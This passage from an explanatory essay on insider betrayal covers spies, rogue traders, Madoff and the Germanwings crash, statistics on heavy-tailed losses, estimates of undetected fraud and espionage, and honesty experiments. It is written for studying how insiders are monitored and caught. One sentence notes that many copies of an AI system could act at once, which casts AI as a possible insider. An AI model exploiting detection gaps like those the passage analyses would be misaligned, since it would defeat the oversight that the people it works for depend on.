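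There are clear exceptions. Velazquez was already working for Cuba when she recruited her fellow student Ana Montes in 1984, and the two travelled to Cuba the following March for training that included practice polygraphs. Montes then took her job at the Defense Intelligence Agency. Kendall Myers and his wife, Gwendolyn, agreed to spy for Cuba in the late 1970s. A Cuban officer told Kendall to find work that would give him access to secrets, and he eventually became an analyst at the State Department. The FBI arrested the couple in 2009, about 30 years after they began. Edward Buchanan was much less successful. He offered to sell secrets to East Germany and the Soviet Union in 1985, when he was still an Air Force student and did not yet have any.

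Infiltrators like Montes and Myers may be more common than the 6 per cent in the British study suggests. A foreign service that places somebody in a job can train that person first, choose the target and arrange safe ways to communicate. Herbig and Wiskoff found that all but one of the Americans recruited by a foreign service passed on information, while a quarter of the spies in their database were caught before they could. If trained spies are harder to catch, a database of caught spies will contain too few of them, but nobody knows how large this error is.

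"Changed after joining" is also an imprecise description. Researchers can often use the databases to date the first act, but not to tell when the motive formed. An honest employee may become bitter after ten years of poor treatment. Another may always have been willing to sell secrets but had no debts, no buyer and nothing worth selling until the tenth year. Both could have truthfully told an interviewer on the day they joined that they had no plans to betray their employer, and both would appear in the British figures as people who decided later.

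Vetting at recruitment will miss both cases. Herbig and Wiskoff therefore recommended putting more effort into reassessing experienced staff. Existing reassessments had a poor record, however. At least six of the spies in their database were reassessed while they were spying and kept their clearances.

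## How much harm one insider did, and what limited it

PERSEREC's database counts every spy once, whether he exposed dozens of sources or failed to sell anything, so the count doesn't measure harm. Some of the best-known figures for harm are guesses or refer to harm an insider could have done. The table lists those figures in a separate column. A dash means that there is no confirmed figure.

| Insider | Time active | Deaths | Money lost | Secrets exposed | Estimates and amounts at risk | Did the institution survive? |
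|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Hanssen, FBI | Three periods over 21 years | At least 3 | – | Dozens of sources and thousands of pages | – | Yes |
| Aldrich Ames, CIA | Almost 9 years | At least 2, both also betrayed by Hanssen | – | More than 10 important sources | More than 20 compromised operations, some perhaps the work of other spies | Yes |
| John Walker and Jerry Whitworth, US Navy | About 17 years | – | – | Keys to the Navy's ciphers | More than a million messages read, according to a KGB defector | Yes |
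| Edward Snowden, NSA | About 11 months | – | – | Fewer than 1,500 documents published by August 2016 | About 1.5 million documents taken, by the government's disputed count | Yes |
| Nick Leeson, Barings | Until February 1995 | – | S$373.9 million by the end of 1994, and much more by February | – | – | No |
| Jérôme Kerviel, Société Générale | About two and a half years | – | €4.9 billion | – | A position of €49 billion | Yes |
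| Kweku Adoboli, UBS | About three years, by his own account | – | $2.3 billion | – | – | Yes |
| Bernard Madoff | At least 8 years | – | Roughly $20 billion of clients' money | – | $64.8 billion on clients' statements, mostly invented | No |
| Germanwings co-pilot | About 10 minutes | 150, including his own | – | – | – | Yes |

Wirecard is missing because several people took part in that fraud and the courts have not finished deciding who they were.

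The harms in this table can't sensibly be added up, because executed sources and financial losses have no common unit. The deaths in the first two rows can't be added together either, because some appear in both.

Kerviel's bank could have lost the whole €49 billion only if the share indices had fallen to zero. It lost €6.4 billion on the position, or about 13 per cent, before subtracting his earlier profit. But each further fall of 1 per cent would have cost about €490 million more, and the bank didn't control the market, so the size of the loss depended partly on luck. The harm from Walker's keys is harder to judge, because the United States and the Soviet Union never fought the war in which the keys might have been far more damaging.

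Survival is also a poor measure for government agencies. The FBI and the CIA cannot go bankrupt, however badly a spy hurts them.

### Losses by rank and number of accomplices

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) has much more data on ordinary betrayals. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 frauds that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

| Who committed the fraud | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration |
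|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months |
| One person | 51% | $55,000 | – |
| Two people | 18% | $125,000 | – |
| Three or more people | 31% | $324,000 | – |

Executives' frauds lasted about three times as long as those of ordinary employees but cost more than nine times as much, so the extra time probably explains only part of the extra cost. Executives also control larger sums and can overrule the people who check them.

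ACFE suggests that accomplices raise losses because people working together can get round controls that would stop one person. For example, if one employee approves invoices and another pays them, neither can easily steal without the other. It may also be that larger frauds need more people. The median loss was highest when the accomplice was a customer, at $372,000, compared with $200,000 when it was another employee.

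More senior insiders usually do more harm, but the worst cases do not follow this pattern. Leeson and Kerviel were not executives, and Walker was a warrant officer. Senior people usually have more access to things worth stealing, but a few junior jobs let someone trade on a bank's credit or handle a navy's cipher keys.

### Why typical cases understate the risk

The median loss in ACFE's cases was $104,000, but the average was $1,457,000. A quarter of the frauds cost $22,000 or less, and a quarter cost $600,000 or more. These figures imply that the costliest quarter accounted for at least 87 per cent of the total loss, which was more than $3.4 billion.

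A distribution like this is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are rare but large enough to account for much of the total. Adding Madoff's fraud to a thousand ordinary ones would multiply the average loss many times over, whereas adding the tallest person in the country to a group of a thousand adults would barely change their average height.

Statisticians often describe a heavy tail with a number called the tail index, α. Above some threshold, the chance that a loss exceeds x is proportional to 1/x^α. Losses above $10 million are a hundred times rarer than losses above $1 million if α is 2, but only ten times rarer if α is 1. When α is 1, losses between $10 million and $100 million therefore add as much to the total as losses between $1 million and $10 million. If α is 1 or below, the distribution's theoretical average is infinite. A bank can't lose an infinite amount, but the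 average of its past losses may never settle, because each new extreme case pushes it up.

Banks have studied this because regulators require them to hold capital against *operational losses*, which come from fraud, mistakes, lawsuits and failed systems. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites Moscadelli's analysis of loss data collected by the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards. Moscadelli estimated tail indices between 0.7 and 1.2 for eight lines of business, with six below 1. With a tail index of 0.7, losses ten times as large are only about five times rarer.

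These estimates are uncertain. Only two of the eight were below 1 by a statistically significant margin, and the data include many losses that no insider caused. *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010) reports evidence that individual banks' losses have a finite average but an infinite variance, while data pooled from many banks may not have a finite average. Even with a finite average, an infinite variance makes past losses a poor guide to future ones.

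One person can account for much of the risk of extreme losses. *Semi-nonparametric Estimation of Operational Risk Capital with Extreme Loss Events* (2021) examined one international bank's records and found that Madoff's scheme was the main reason its losses from external fraud were heavy-tailed. Without his scheme, external fraud would have looked much less risky.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99 insiders each cost their employers $50,000 and one costs $100 million. The average is about $1.05 million. A researcher who picks 20 of the 100 cases at random has an 80 per cent chance of missing the $100 million case, and would then put the average at $50,000. Studying the 20 cases more carefully would not correct the mistake. An employer deciding how closely to monitor a job should therefore ask what the worst person in it could do, as well as what past offenders usually did. A disaster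 may still be unlikely in any particular job, and there are too few extreme cases on record to estimate how likely one is.

### The Germanwings crash

On 24 March 2015 a Germanwings Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf crashed into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 144 passengers and six crew. France's air accident authority, the BEA, concluded in *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016) that the co-pilot had planned the crash and carried it out to kill himself.

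The captain left the cockpit after the aircraft reached its cruising altitude of 38,000 feet. About half a minute later, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. He kept the door locked and did not answer calls from the captain or air traffic controllers. Somebody struck the door violently at least five times. The aircraft hit the ground 10 minutes and 13 seconds after the co-pilot changed the setting.

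Other people noticed the problem long before the impact. A controller queried the aircraft's altitude less than three minutes into the descent, and about 45 seconds later somebody outside the cockpit asked to come in. More than six minutes remained, but nobody could get through the door. A French fighter jet took off seven minutes after the crash. Earlier detection would have reduced the harm in most of the spy and fraud cases, but here it could not help without a way to take back control.

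The cockpit door was so strong because, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required doors that could resist bullets and forced entry. Cabin crew could enter an emergency code if the pilots fell ill, but a pilot inside could override it and disable the keypad for five minutes at a time. The BEA did not recommend a new design, because it considered an attack from the cabin the greater danger. The same kind of door had helped in 2012, when a JetBlue captain became incoherent during a flight and left the cockpit. His co-pilot kept him out, passengers restrained him, and the aircraft landed safely.

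There had been warning signs that the airline could not see. On the flight to Barcelona that morning, the co-pilot repeatedly selected an altitude of 100 feet while the captain was out of the cockpit, apparently as a rehearsal. He went back to a normal altitude two seconds before the captain asked to come back in. This did not stand out to French controllers because the aircraft was already descending with permission and their screens did not show the altitude a pilot had selected.

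The co-pilot had severe depression in 2008 and 2009, and his medical certificate would have become invalid if the depression returned. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital. Doctors wrote him several sick notes, but he did not send all of them to Germanwings, and he flew on days he was supposed to be off sick. None of the doctors told the authorities. Under German law, they could be imprisoned for breaking confidentiality, and the exception for imminent danger was vague. The pilots who had flown with him reported no concerns, and his instructors had rated him above standard.

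The safety rules depended on pilots reporting their own illnesses. The co-pilot risked losing his career if he reported his, and he had borrowed about €41,000 for his training. The illness may also have affected his judgment. BEA therefore recommended better financial protection for pilots who lose their licences and clearer rules on when doctors should report a patient. The illness also affects how much blame he deserves, but he still deliberately used the access his employer had given him to crash the plane.

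Three days after the crash, the European aviation regulator recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. BEA thought this would make such a crash harder but not impossible. In 1982 a Japan Airlines captain with schizophrenia pushed the controls forward just before landing while his co-pilot tried to pull them back, and 24 people died. In 1994 a Royal Air Maroc captain deliberately crashed with his co-pilot beside him, killing 44. A second pilot can take over from a colleague who faints, but may not be able to overpower one who is determined to crash.

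### What limited the harm

Spies who sell secrets need a buyer. When Hanssen approached a GRU officer in 1993, the officer turned him away, and Hanssen did not sell anything again until 1999. Fear of the investigation that followed may have stopped him as much as the refusal did. This limit did not apply to Manning and Snowden, who gave their material away.

The need for helpers can also limit harm, since a helper may refuse or talk. But half the frauds in ACFE's data had only one perpetrator. Walker's recruiting made the harm worse, because Whitworth kept supplying keys for years after Walker left the Navy.

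Hiding a betrayal can take a lot of time. Société Générale's inspectors thought managing the false trades was probably a major workload for Kerviel, on top of his legitimate job. This may be one reason he avoided holidays. ACFE puts the median loss at $250,000 in frauds where the perpetrator refused to take holidays, more than twice the figure for all cases, though large frauds may simply need more attention. Working hours hardly limited Hanssen. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, he spent hours in a closed file room in New York reading about Soviet spies when he was still on a criminal squad and had no reason to be there. Later, at the State Department, his official duties filled only a few hours a day.

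Settlement dates forced Kerviel to keep replacing his false trades, and in January 2008 he cancelled eight of them a day too late. He had met such deadlines for the previous two and a half years, and they did not stop him from building his largest position that same month. Madoff had no settlement deadlines to meet because his trades never took place.

Madoff needed cash to pay clients, and his scheme ended when they asked for more than he had. Leeson's futures needed cash too, but his bank's London office kept sending it, so he was limited only by the bank's capital, which his losses wiped out. Kerviel's futures required only deposits, so cash hardly limited him.

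An insider who has to be physically present can do only a limited amount of harm at once. Ames carried documents out of the CIA in plastic bags, and the Germanwings co-pilot could crash only the aircraft he was in. But the cipher keys Walker sold exposed messages to and from ships he had never boarded, and Snowden could reach documents from across the NSA without leaving Hawaii. Physical presence may limit AI systems even less, because many copies of one system can run at once.

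Most of these insiders also wanted to stay alive and out of prison. Hanssen claimed that a serious risk of detection would have deterred him. The Germanwings co-pilot intended to die, so neither punishment nor danger could deter him. He only had to avoid being stopped, so he waited until he was alone in the cockpit.

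## Estimating the betrayals that were never found

PERSEREC's database of spies and ACFE's average losses include only betrayals that somebody discovered. Employers need to know about the people who work for them now, most of whom are loyal. To apply the data to those people, we have to make assumptions about the betrayals nobody found. In a few instances, outside evidence has revealed some that had been missed.

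### Debts among spies and spies among debtors

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 person in 10,000 with access to secrets is a spy, and that 30 per cent of spies have serious debts, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. A workforce of a million then contains 100 spies, 30 of them in debt, and 999,900 loyal people, 99,990 of them in debt. A security officer who investigated everyone in debt would check about 100,000 people to find 30 spies, or about 3 for every 10,000 people checked, and would miss the other 70.

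The officer needs the chance that somebody with debts is a spy, which is 0.03 per cent, not the chance that a spy has debts, which is 30 per cent. Debts triple the risk, so they are worth considering alongside other evidence, but the risk is still very small.

The 30 per cent also describes only the spies who were caught. Investigators look at bank accounts, so they may catch indebted spies more easily. Suppose 10 per cent of spies have debts, the same as everyone else, but investigators are four times as likely to catch the indebted ones. About 31 per cent of caught spies would then have debts. The database would look almost the same as before, even though knowing who had debts would not help identify spies.

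Missing cases also make betrayals seem shorter than they are. If an employer has a 5 per cent chance each year of catching any given betrayer, catching one will take 20 years on average. But a researcher who looks today at betrayals that began ten years ago can count only the 40 per cent or so that the employer has discovered. Those lasted about five years on average, so the employer will seem to catch betrayers four times as fast as it does.

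The error can also go the other way, because short betrayals will be missing too. Someone who sells one document, takes fright and stops may never be noticed. Robert Hanssen's first period of spying ended in 1981, and the FBI might never have found out about it if he had not started again.

### What a clean record is worth

Similar arithmetic shows how much an employer learns from years in which nothing comes to light. Let p be the chance that a new employee is a betrayer, and h the chance that the employer catches an active betrayer in any one year. A betrayer gets through one year with probability 1 − h, and through n years with probability (1 − h)^n. Loyal employees always get through. After n clean years, the chance that an employee is a betrayer is therefore:

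p(1 − h)^n / [p(1 − h)^n + 1 − p]

If p is 1 per cent, a group of 10,000 new employees contains 100 betrayers. With h at 5 per cent, about 60 betrayers remain after ten years, alongside 9,900 loyal colleagues. The chance that a remaining employee is a betrayer has then fallen from 1 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. With h at 50 per cent, it falls to about 0.001 per cent.

| Clean years | Employer catches 5% of betrayers a year | 20% a year | 50% a year |
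|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 5 | 1 in 130 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 3,200 |
| 10 | 1 in 170 | 1 in 920 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 280 | 1 in 8,600 | 1 in 100 million |

If an organisation catches 5 per cent of its betrayers each year, an employee would need a clean record of about 45 years, longer than most careers, to cut the risk that they are a betrayer to a tenth of what it was on their first day. The invented intelligence service described earlier, where a betrayer had a 70 per cent chance of going ten years undetected, caught only about 3.5 per cent of betrayers a year.

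The formula assumes that the employer knows p and h, that h is the same every year and for every betrayer, that nobody falsely accuses loyal staff, and that betrayers are no likelier than others to leave. It also assumes that a betrayer is active throughout, but Hanssen stopped for years at a time. An employer learns little from a year without a detection if the betrayer was inactive that year.

Most known betrayers also began some time after they were hired. Suppose nobody is a betrayer on the first day, but each loyal employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming one each year. If the employer catches 5 per cent of active betrayers a year, an employee with a clean ten-year record has about a 0.8 per cent chance of being a betrayer, which is a greater risk than a new recruit poses. If the employer catches 50 per cent a year, the chance stays at about 0.1 per cent.

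Some betrayers are also much more careful than others. Imagine that 50 of the 100 betrayers are careless, with a 50 per cent chance of being found out each year, and that the other 50 are careful, with a 1 per cent chance. The average chance in the first year is 25.5 per cent. An employer who applied that average to everybody would expect about 5 undetected betrayers after ten years, but there would be about 45, nearly all of them careful. The later years of a clean record are therefore weaker evidence of loyalty than the first few.

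In practice, h is the hardest part to estimate, because an employer knows how many betrayers it has caught but not how many there were in total.

### The Venona messages

In February 1943 the US Army's codebreakers began to study telegrams between Moscow and Soviet missions abroad. According to *Venona* (Haynes and Klehr, 2017), Colonel Carter Clarke ordered the work to find out whether Stalin was negotiating a separate peace with Hitler. The codebreakers found no sign of this, but they did find Soviet spies. The project, later called Venona, lasted until 1980.

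Soviet clerks used a codebook to turn words into numbers, then added random numbers from a pad that only the sender and receiver had. If clerks use each page only once, nobody else can read the messages. But the Soviet centre that made the pads apparently reused some pages. When two messages share a page, a codebreaker can subtract one from the other, which cancels the random numbers and leaves the difference between the two coded texts. In December 1946 the linguist Meredith Gardner used the codebreakers' work to read a two-year-old message listing leading scientists on the atomic bomb project.

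The Americans and their British partners eventually translated about 3,000 Soviet messages. Haynes and Klehr count 349 citizens, immigrants and permanent residents of the United States who had a covert relationship with Soviet intelligence. Investigators never learned the real names of nearly 200 of them. Prosecutors charged only a handful of the rest. Theodore Hall, a physicist who gave Moscow secrets from the Los Alamos laboratory, did not confess when the FBI questioned him. The messages were the only direct evidence against him, and the government would not reveal them in court, so he never stood trial.

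The 349 are also an incomplete count. According to the NSA's *Venona Story* (2019), the codebreakers could read 49 per cent of the messages that the KGB's New York office sent to Moscow in 1944, 15 per cent of those from 1943 and 1.8 per cent of those from 1942. If the readable messages had been a random sample, an agent mentioned in three messages in 1944 would have had an 87 per cent chance of appearing in at least one readable message, compared with 5 per cent for an agent mentioned in three messages in 1942.

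These percentages are rough, because the sample depended on which pages the Soviets had reused, and many messages were only partly readable. But they suggest that Venona revealed most of the agents who came up regularly in the 1944 New York messages, and few of those who came up only in 1942. According to the NSA, most of the unidentified cover names in the New York messages appear three times or fewer. Other cover names probably appeared only in messages nobody could read.

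The count may also include people who did little or no spying. The NSA describes several hundred people as assets or contacts *claimed* by the Soviet services. Soviet officers had the same incentive as their Abwehr counterparts to exaggerate their achievements. The KGB also gave cover names to public figures who had nothing to do with espionage, such as President Roosevelt (KAPITAN).

Some identifications came much later. In the 1990s Alexander Vassiliev, a Russian journalist who had served in the KGB, took notes from its archives. The Wilson Center's *Vassiliev Notebooks and Venona Index Concordance* (2014) lists the cover names in his notes and in the Venona messages. It identifies ACORN as Bela Gold, for example, but leaves many of the other names unidentified.

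Moscow knew about Venona early on. Bill Weisband, who worked in the Russian section of the codebreakers' headquarters, was a KGB agent, and Kim Philby received summaries of the translations while posted to Washington. Moscow could warn its agents, but it could not take back messages that the Americans had already copied.

### The East German files and the Mitrokhin archive

East Germany's foreign intelligence service, part of the Stasi, destroyed most of its files as it shut down in 1990. But the CIA had obtained microfilm of its card indexes, which helped investigators match agents' code names with their real names. One of the spies they identified was Rainer Rupp, who had passed NATO secrets to East Germany for more than a decade. German police arrested him in 1993, after East Germany had ceased to exist.

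Historians who have studied the surviving records think that about 1,500 West Germans were working for the service in the late 1980s. Counting the cards alone would give far too high a number, because the service also kept cards on agents' relatives and on people it was interested in.

The economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson used the service's records to study what its industrial spying achieved. *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) reports their estimate that, without the stolen information, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. A relatively small number of high-quality items produced most of the gain. The receiving service's records are useful for such studies because they can include deliveries from agents whom West Germany never caught.

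Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist, secretly copied notes from the agency's foreign intelligence files between 1972 and 1984 and hid them at his country house. British intelligence brought him and the notes, now known as the Mitrokhin archive, to Britain in 1992. The KGB does not seem to have noticed what he was doing while he worked there.

Mitrokhin's notes helped the FBI catch Robert Lipka, who had sold documents to the KGB in the 1960s as a young soldier working at the NSA. The FBI arrested him in 1996, almost 30 years after he left the agency. The notes also exposed Melita Norwood, a British secretary who had given Moscow information about atomic research. The public learned about her in 1999, when she was 87. MI5 had suspected her since the 1960s but had no evidence it could use in court, and prosecutors never charged her.

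Mitrokhin's notes do not give a full count of KGB agents. He chose what to copy, and outside historians cannot compare most of his notes with the original files.

All of these sources list people who worked for a foreign intelligence service, so they would not include a leaker such as Chelsea Manning or a clerk who stole from the till. To calculate a detection rate from such a list, a researcher would also have to establish how many of the listed agents the victims had already found themselves.

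### Estimating hidden corporate fraud

The collapse of Arthur Andersen gave economists a way to estimate what share of corporate fraud is detected. Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited about a fifth of large American listed companies, including Enron, whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. Andersen collapsed the following year, so its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for anything Andersen had missed. Journalists and short sellers were also suspicious of its former clients.

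*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compared these companies with the clients of other auditors. The share of companies caught committing fraud equals the share that commit it multiplied by the chance that a fraud is discovered. Researchers can normally observe only the share caught.

Suppose that 9 per cent of Andersen's clients and 9 per cent of other companies were committing fraud when Andersen collapsed. If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's former clients, but only 3 per cent of the other companies were caught, researchers could divide 3 by 9 and conclude that about a third of frauds come to light in normal times. They would not need to know the true rate in advance, but they would have to assume that fraud was equally common in both groups before the collapse and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients.

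The study covered companies with more than $750 million in assets, of which 353 were former Andersen clients and 2,404 were not. It counted frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Nobody had expected Andersen to collapse, so fear of the extra scrutiny could not have deterred these frauds. The study used four measures of misconduct.

| Measure | Cases | Estimated share detected in normal times |
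|---|---|---|
| Fraud exposed by auditors | 21 | 29% |
| Corrections to published accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud lawsuits | 63 | 47% |
| SEC enforcement releases on accounting | 59 | 52% |

Their best estimate, which combines the first two measures, is 33 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 24 to 45 per cent. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4 per cent of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33 suggests that about 10 per cent were committing it in total, with an interval of 7 to 14 per cent.

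### Objections to the estimate

The extra scrutiny almost certainly missed some frauds at Andersen's former clients. If so, the normal detection rate is below 33 per cent and there is more hidden fraud than Dyck and colleagues estimate, which is why they call their 10 per cent a lower bound.

An error in the other assumption would have the opposite effect. If fraud was one and a half times as common among Andersen's clients as elsewhere, the normal detection rate would be 50 per cent instead of 33. The economists compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. They also repeated the experiment for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny had faded, and found no significant difference between the groups. These are good checks, but four of the eight measures count only misconduct that came to light, and the others are scores that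 predict it from a company's accounts. If Andersen was more lenient than other auditors, its clients could have had just as much known fraud and more hidden fraud. Two earlier studies the economists cite found no sign of such leniency, but a third found that clients of Andersen's office in Houston, where Enron was based, massaged their reported profits more than those of rival firms' Houston offices. The economists therefore compared companies in Texas separately and found no significant difference there either.

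Dyck and colleagues report that their results hardly change when they leave out particular industries. This is true of the estimate based on corrections to accounts, but the estimate for fraud exposed by auditors rises from 29 to 59 per cent without communications and transport companies. With only 21 cases, a handful of companies can shift the estimate that much, so the corrections are the more reliable part of the evidence for the 33 per cent figure.

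However, a correction is not necessarily evidence of fraud, since a new auditor may just disagree with the old one about a matter of judgement. Using corrections to estimate hidden securities fraud also assumes that corrections and fraud are equally hard to detect. If we instead use the 47 per cent detection rate from the securities fraud lawsuits, the share of companies committing such fraud falls from 10 to about 7 per cent. The economists prefer the lower rate because some of the lawsuits concern misconduct such as price fixing, which a new auditor would be unlikely to discover.

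Even the known frauds in the study are only allegations. The companies settled the lawsuits, so no court decided whether anyone had intended to deceive.

Other methods give higher figures. Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues (2023), in *The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation*, used a statistical model to estimate that 22.3 per cent of listed companies misrepresent their finances. They use a different definition and include smaller companies, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. The model was built from cases in which regulators had taken action, so it may work less well for kinds of misconduct that regulators tend to miss.

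An earlier version of that study, *The Prevalence and Costs of Financial Misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Koski and colleagues, 2020), put the average violation at 3.1 years. If a fraud of that length has a one in three chance of coming to light, the chance of discovery is about 12 per cent a year. This figure is very rough, but it is much closer to the 5 per cent in the clean-record example than to the 50 per cent. It applies to companies that publish accounts and have outside auditors, and a spy's employer may be less likely to discover a betrayal in any given year.

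### Counting everyone who could have betrayed

Nowrasteh, of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours freer immigration, compared known spies with the whole American population. He counted 1,485 people identified as having committed espionage or related crimes on American soil between 1990 and 2019. Of these, 890 were born abroad, 583 were born in the United States, and the origins of the other 12 were unknown.

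Most of the identified spies were immigrants, but estimating the risk from a typical immigrant also requires population figures. Using these, Nowrasteh calculated that about 1 in 2.2 million foreign-born residents was identified each year as having committed such a crime, compared with 1 in 13.1 million people born in the country. The rate for immigrants is about six times as high, but still tiny. He concludes that the risk justifies excluding suspected spies, but not a general ban on immigration from China.

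Nowrasteh's rates cover only the people the authorities identified, and the difference between the two groups may partly reflect where the authorities looked. In 2018, for example, the Justice Department set up a programme to pursue Chinese espionage. Nowrasteh also suggests that many of China's spies are amateurs who make mistakes and get caught. If immigrants who spy are easier to catch than other spies, the true difference is smaller than sixfold.

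Many of the people he counts were not insiders. About two-thirds of the offences against the government were violations of arms export law, and many of the Mexicans on his list had sold weapons to drug cartels and other criminals.

The population figures have the opposite problem, because they include children, pensioners and others who never had access to secrets. Herbig's database contains about 38 Americans who began spying between 1990 and 2015 and held a security clearance at the time. If about four million people held clearances in a typical year, roughly 1 in 2.7 million of them began spying each year. That is almost five times Nowrasteh's rate for people born in the United States, although he counted far more offenders than Herbig did.

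A security clearance is only a rough measure of opportunity. Some people who hold one rarely see anything a foreign government would buy, and most have probably never had an offer. Outside experiments, researchers hardly ever know how many people had a real chance to betray and turned it down.

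## Experiments in which people could cheat unseen

Economists can run experiments that offer hundreds of people the same chance to cheat for money without being caught, and count everyone who took part, honest or not. They usually have each person roll a die or toss a coin in private and report the result, and they pay more for some results than for others. They never learn any one person's actual result, but they know roughly what a large group of honest people would report.

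### How a group's reports reveal lying

Suppose 600 people each roll a die in private, and anyone who reports a six gets $5. If everyone is honest, about 100 will report a six. If 200 do, and everyone who rolled a six reported it, then about 100 of the other 500 people lied, or one in five. The economists still can't tell who lied, because about half of the 200 really did roll a six. An accusation against any one of them would be about as likely to be wrong as right.

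The number of sixes also varies by chance. In 600 honest rolls, it will fall between about 82 and 118 95% of the time. A total of 200 is therefore overwhelming evidence of lying, while a total of 110 is hardly any evidence.

Between 2004 and 2007, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi had students in Zurich roll a die in private and report the first roll (*Lies in Disguise*, 2008). A student who reported a number from one to five received that many Swiss francs, each worth about 80 American cents, and a student who reported a six received nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room and encouraged the students to roll again to check that the die was fair, so the number left showing could not reveal whether a student had lied.

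| Payoff claimed, in francs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if everyone is honest | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 389 students, first time | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |

Nobody had a financial reason to falsely claim zero, so the 6.4 per cent who claimed it were probably telling the truth. Since honest students should roll each of the six numbers equally often, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi multiplied 6.4 by six and estimated that about 39 per cent of the students were honest. They estimated that at most 22 per cent would have claimed five francs whatever they rolled. Others lied but claimed only four francs, perhaps because four looks less suspicious than five.

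Fear of the experimenter's suspicions can't fully explain this restraint. In another version, students took their pay from an envelope of coins and dropped the rest, sealed, into a box by the door, so nobody could tell who had claimed what. They claimed about as much as other students. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi suggest that people who lie a little are partly protecting their view of themselves as honest. Some may also dislike being greedy. Five of 34 students took less than the maximum when they could simply choose an amount, without rolling a die or having to lie.

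### Students who had the chance twice

The economists ran the task at the end of other experiments, and 111 students happened to do it twice, some under slightly different rules. The share claiming one of the two highest payoffs rose from 52 per cent the first time to 77 per cent the second.

Many students who seemed honest on their first visit appear to have been willing to lie on their second. On the first visit, 53 of the 111 students claimed one of the four lowest payoffs, as honest people do two times in three and determined liars almost never do. On the second, 66 per cent of these 53 claimed one of the two highest payoffs, twice the share that honest rolls would produce. This suggests that about half of them were now willing to claim a high payoff whatever they rolled. Their first claims still helped predict their second, because the figure among the other 58 students was 88 per cent.

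Some of the students may have suspected a hidden check the first time and then learned that there wasn't one. They may also have realised that other people lied. When Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi asked 41 newcomers and 19 experienced students to guess what earlier participants had claimed, 12 of the newcomers and none of the experienced students expected the even spread that honest people would produce.

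These groups are small, but the result is a reason for caution about treating a clean record as evidence of honesty. A low claim in this task is better evidence than an ordinary year of service, because a low claim costs the student money and liars seldom make one.

### How much people gave up, and why

The new students in Zurich were less honest than the average participant in such experiments. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, measured as the difference between the highest possible claim and what honest people would have earned. The Zurich students gave up about 60 per cent.

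Abeler and his co-authors then worked out what different motives would predict and ran new experiments to distinguish between them. Pure self-interest explained the results poorly. The best-fitting explanation combined a wish to be honest with a wish to appear honest. The wish to appear honest should give an employer little reassurance, since Robert Hanssen appeared honest for two decades.

Raising the stakes has usually made little difference to how much people lie. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tripled the payoffs and found no clear increase in lying. *Incentives and cheating* describes a similar private die roll with prizes of $1, $5, $20 and $50, and again people did not lie more for larger sums. But lying did increase with the prize when participants thought of a number before rolling and then said whether the die had matched it. A camera could in principle record a die roll, but not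 the number somebody had in mind. People may therefore hold back from lying for larger prizes partly because they can imagine being found out, even when nobody could find out.

Results also vary with the task. *The truth about lies* (2019), which combined 565 experiments using dice, coins, puzzles and messages between players, called the findings on when people cheat partly unclear and even contradictory. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi cite a field study in which customers taking newspapers from an unattended box paid on average only a third of the price.

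### Lost wallets in 40 countries

*Civic honesty around the globe*, by Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, tested employees who did not know they were in an experiment. Research assistants handed in 17,303 wallets at banks, hotels, museums, post offices, police stations and similar places in 355 cities, each time telling an employee at the counter that they had found the wallet in the street. Each wallet was a transparent card case containing a key, a grocery list and three business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45, and in three countries some held $94.15. The researchers counted how many employees emailed the owner within 100 days.

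They also asked members of the public and academic economists to predict the results for the United States.

| Money in the wallet | Reported, 40 countries | Reported, US, UK and Poland | Public's prediction, US | Economists' prediction, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 51% | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | – | 72% | 55% | 66% |

In 38 of the 40 countries, employees were more likely to report a wallet if it had money in it, which neither group of forecasters expected. Cohn and colleagues found that security cameras, the presence of other people and local laws on lost property did not meaningfully change the effect of money. The employees also weren't keeping the cash and returning the rest, because the wallets the researchers collected still contained more than 98 per cent of it.

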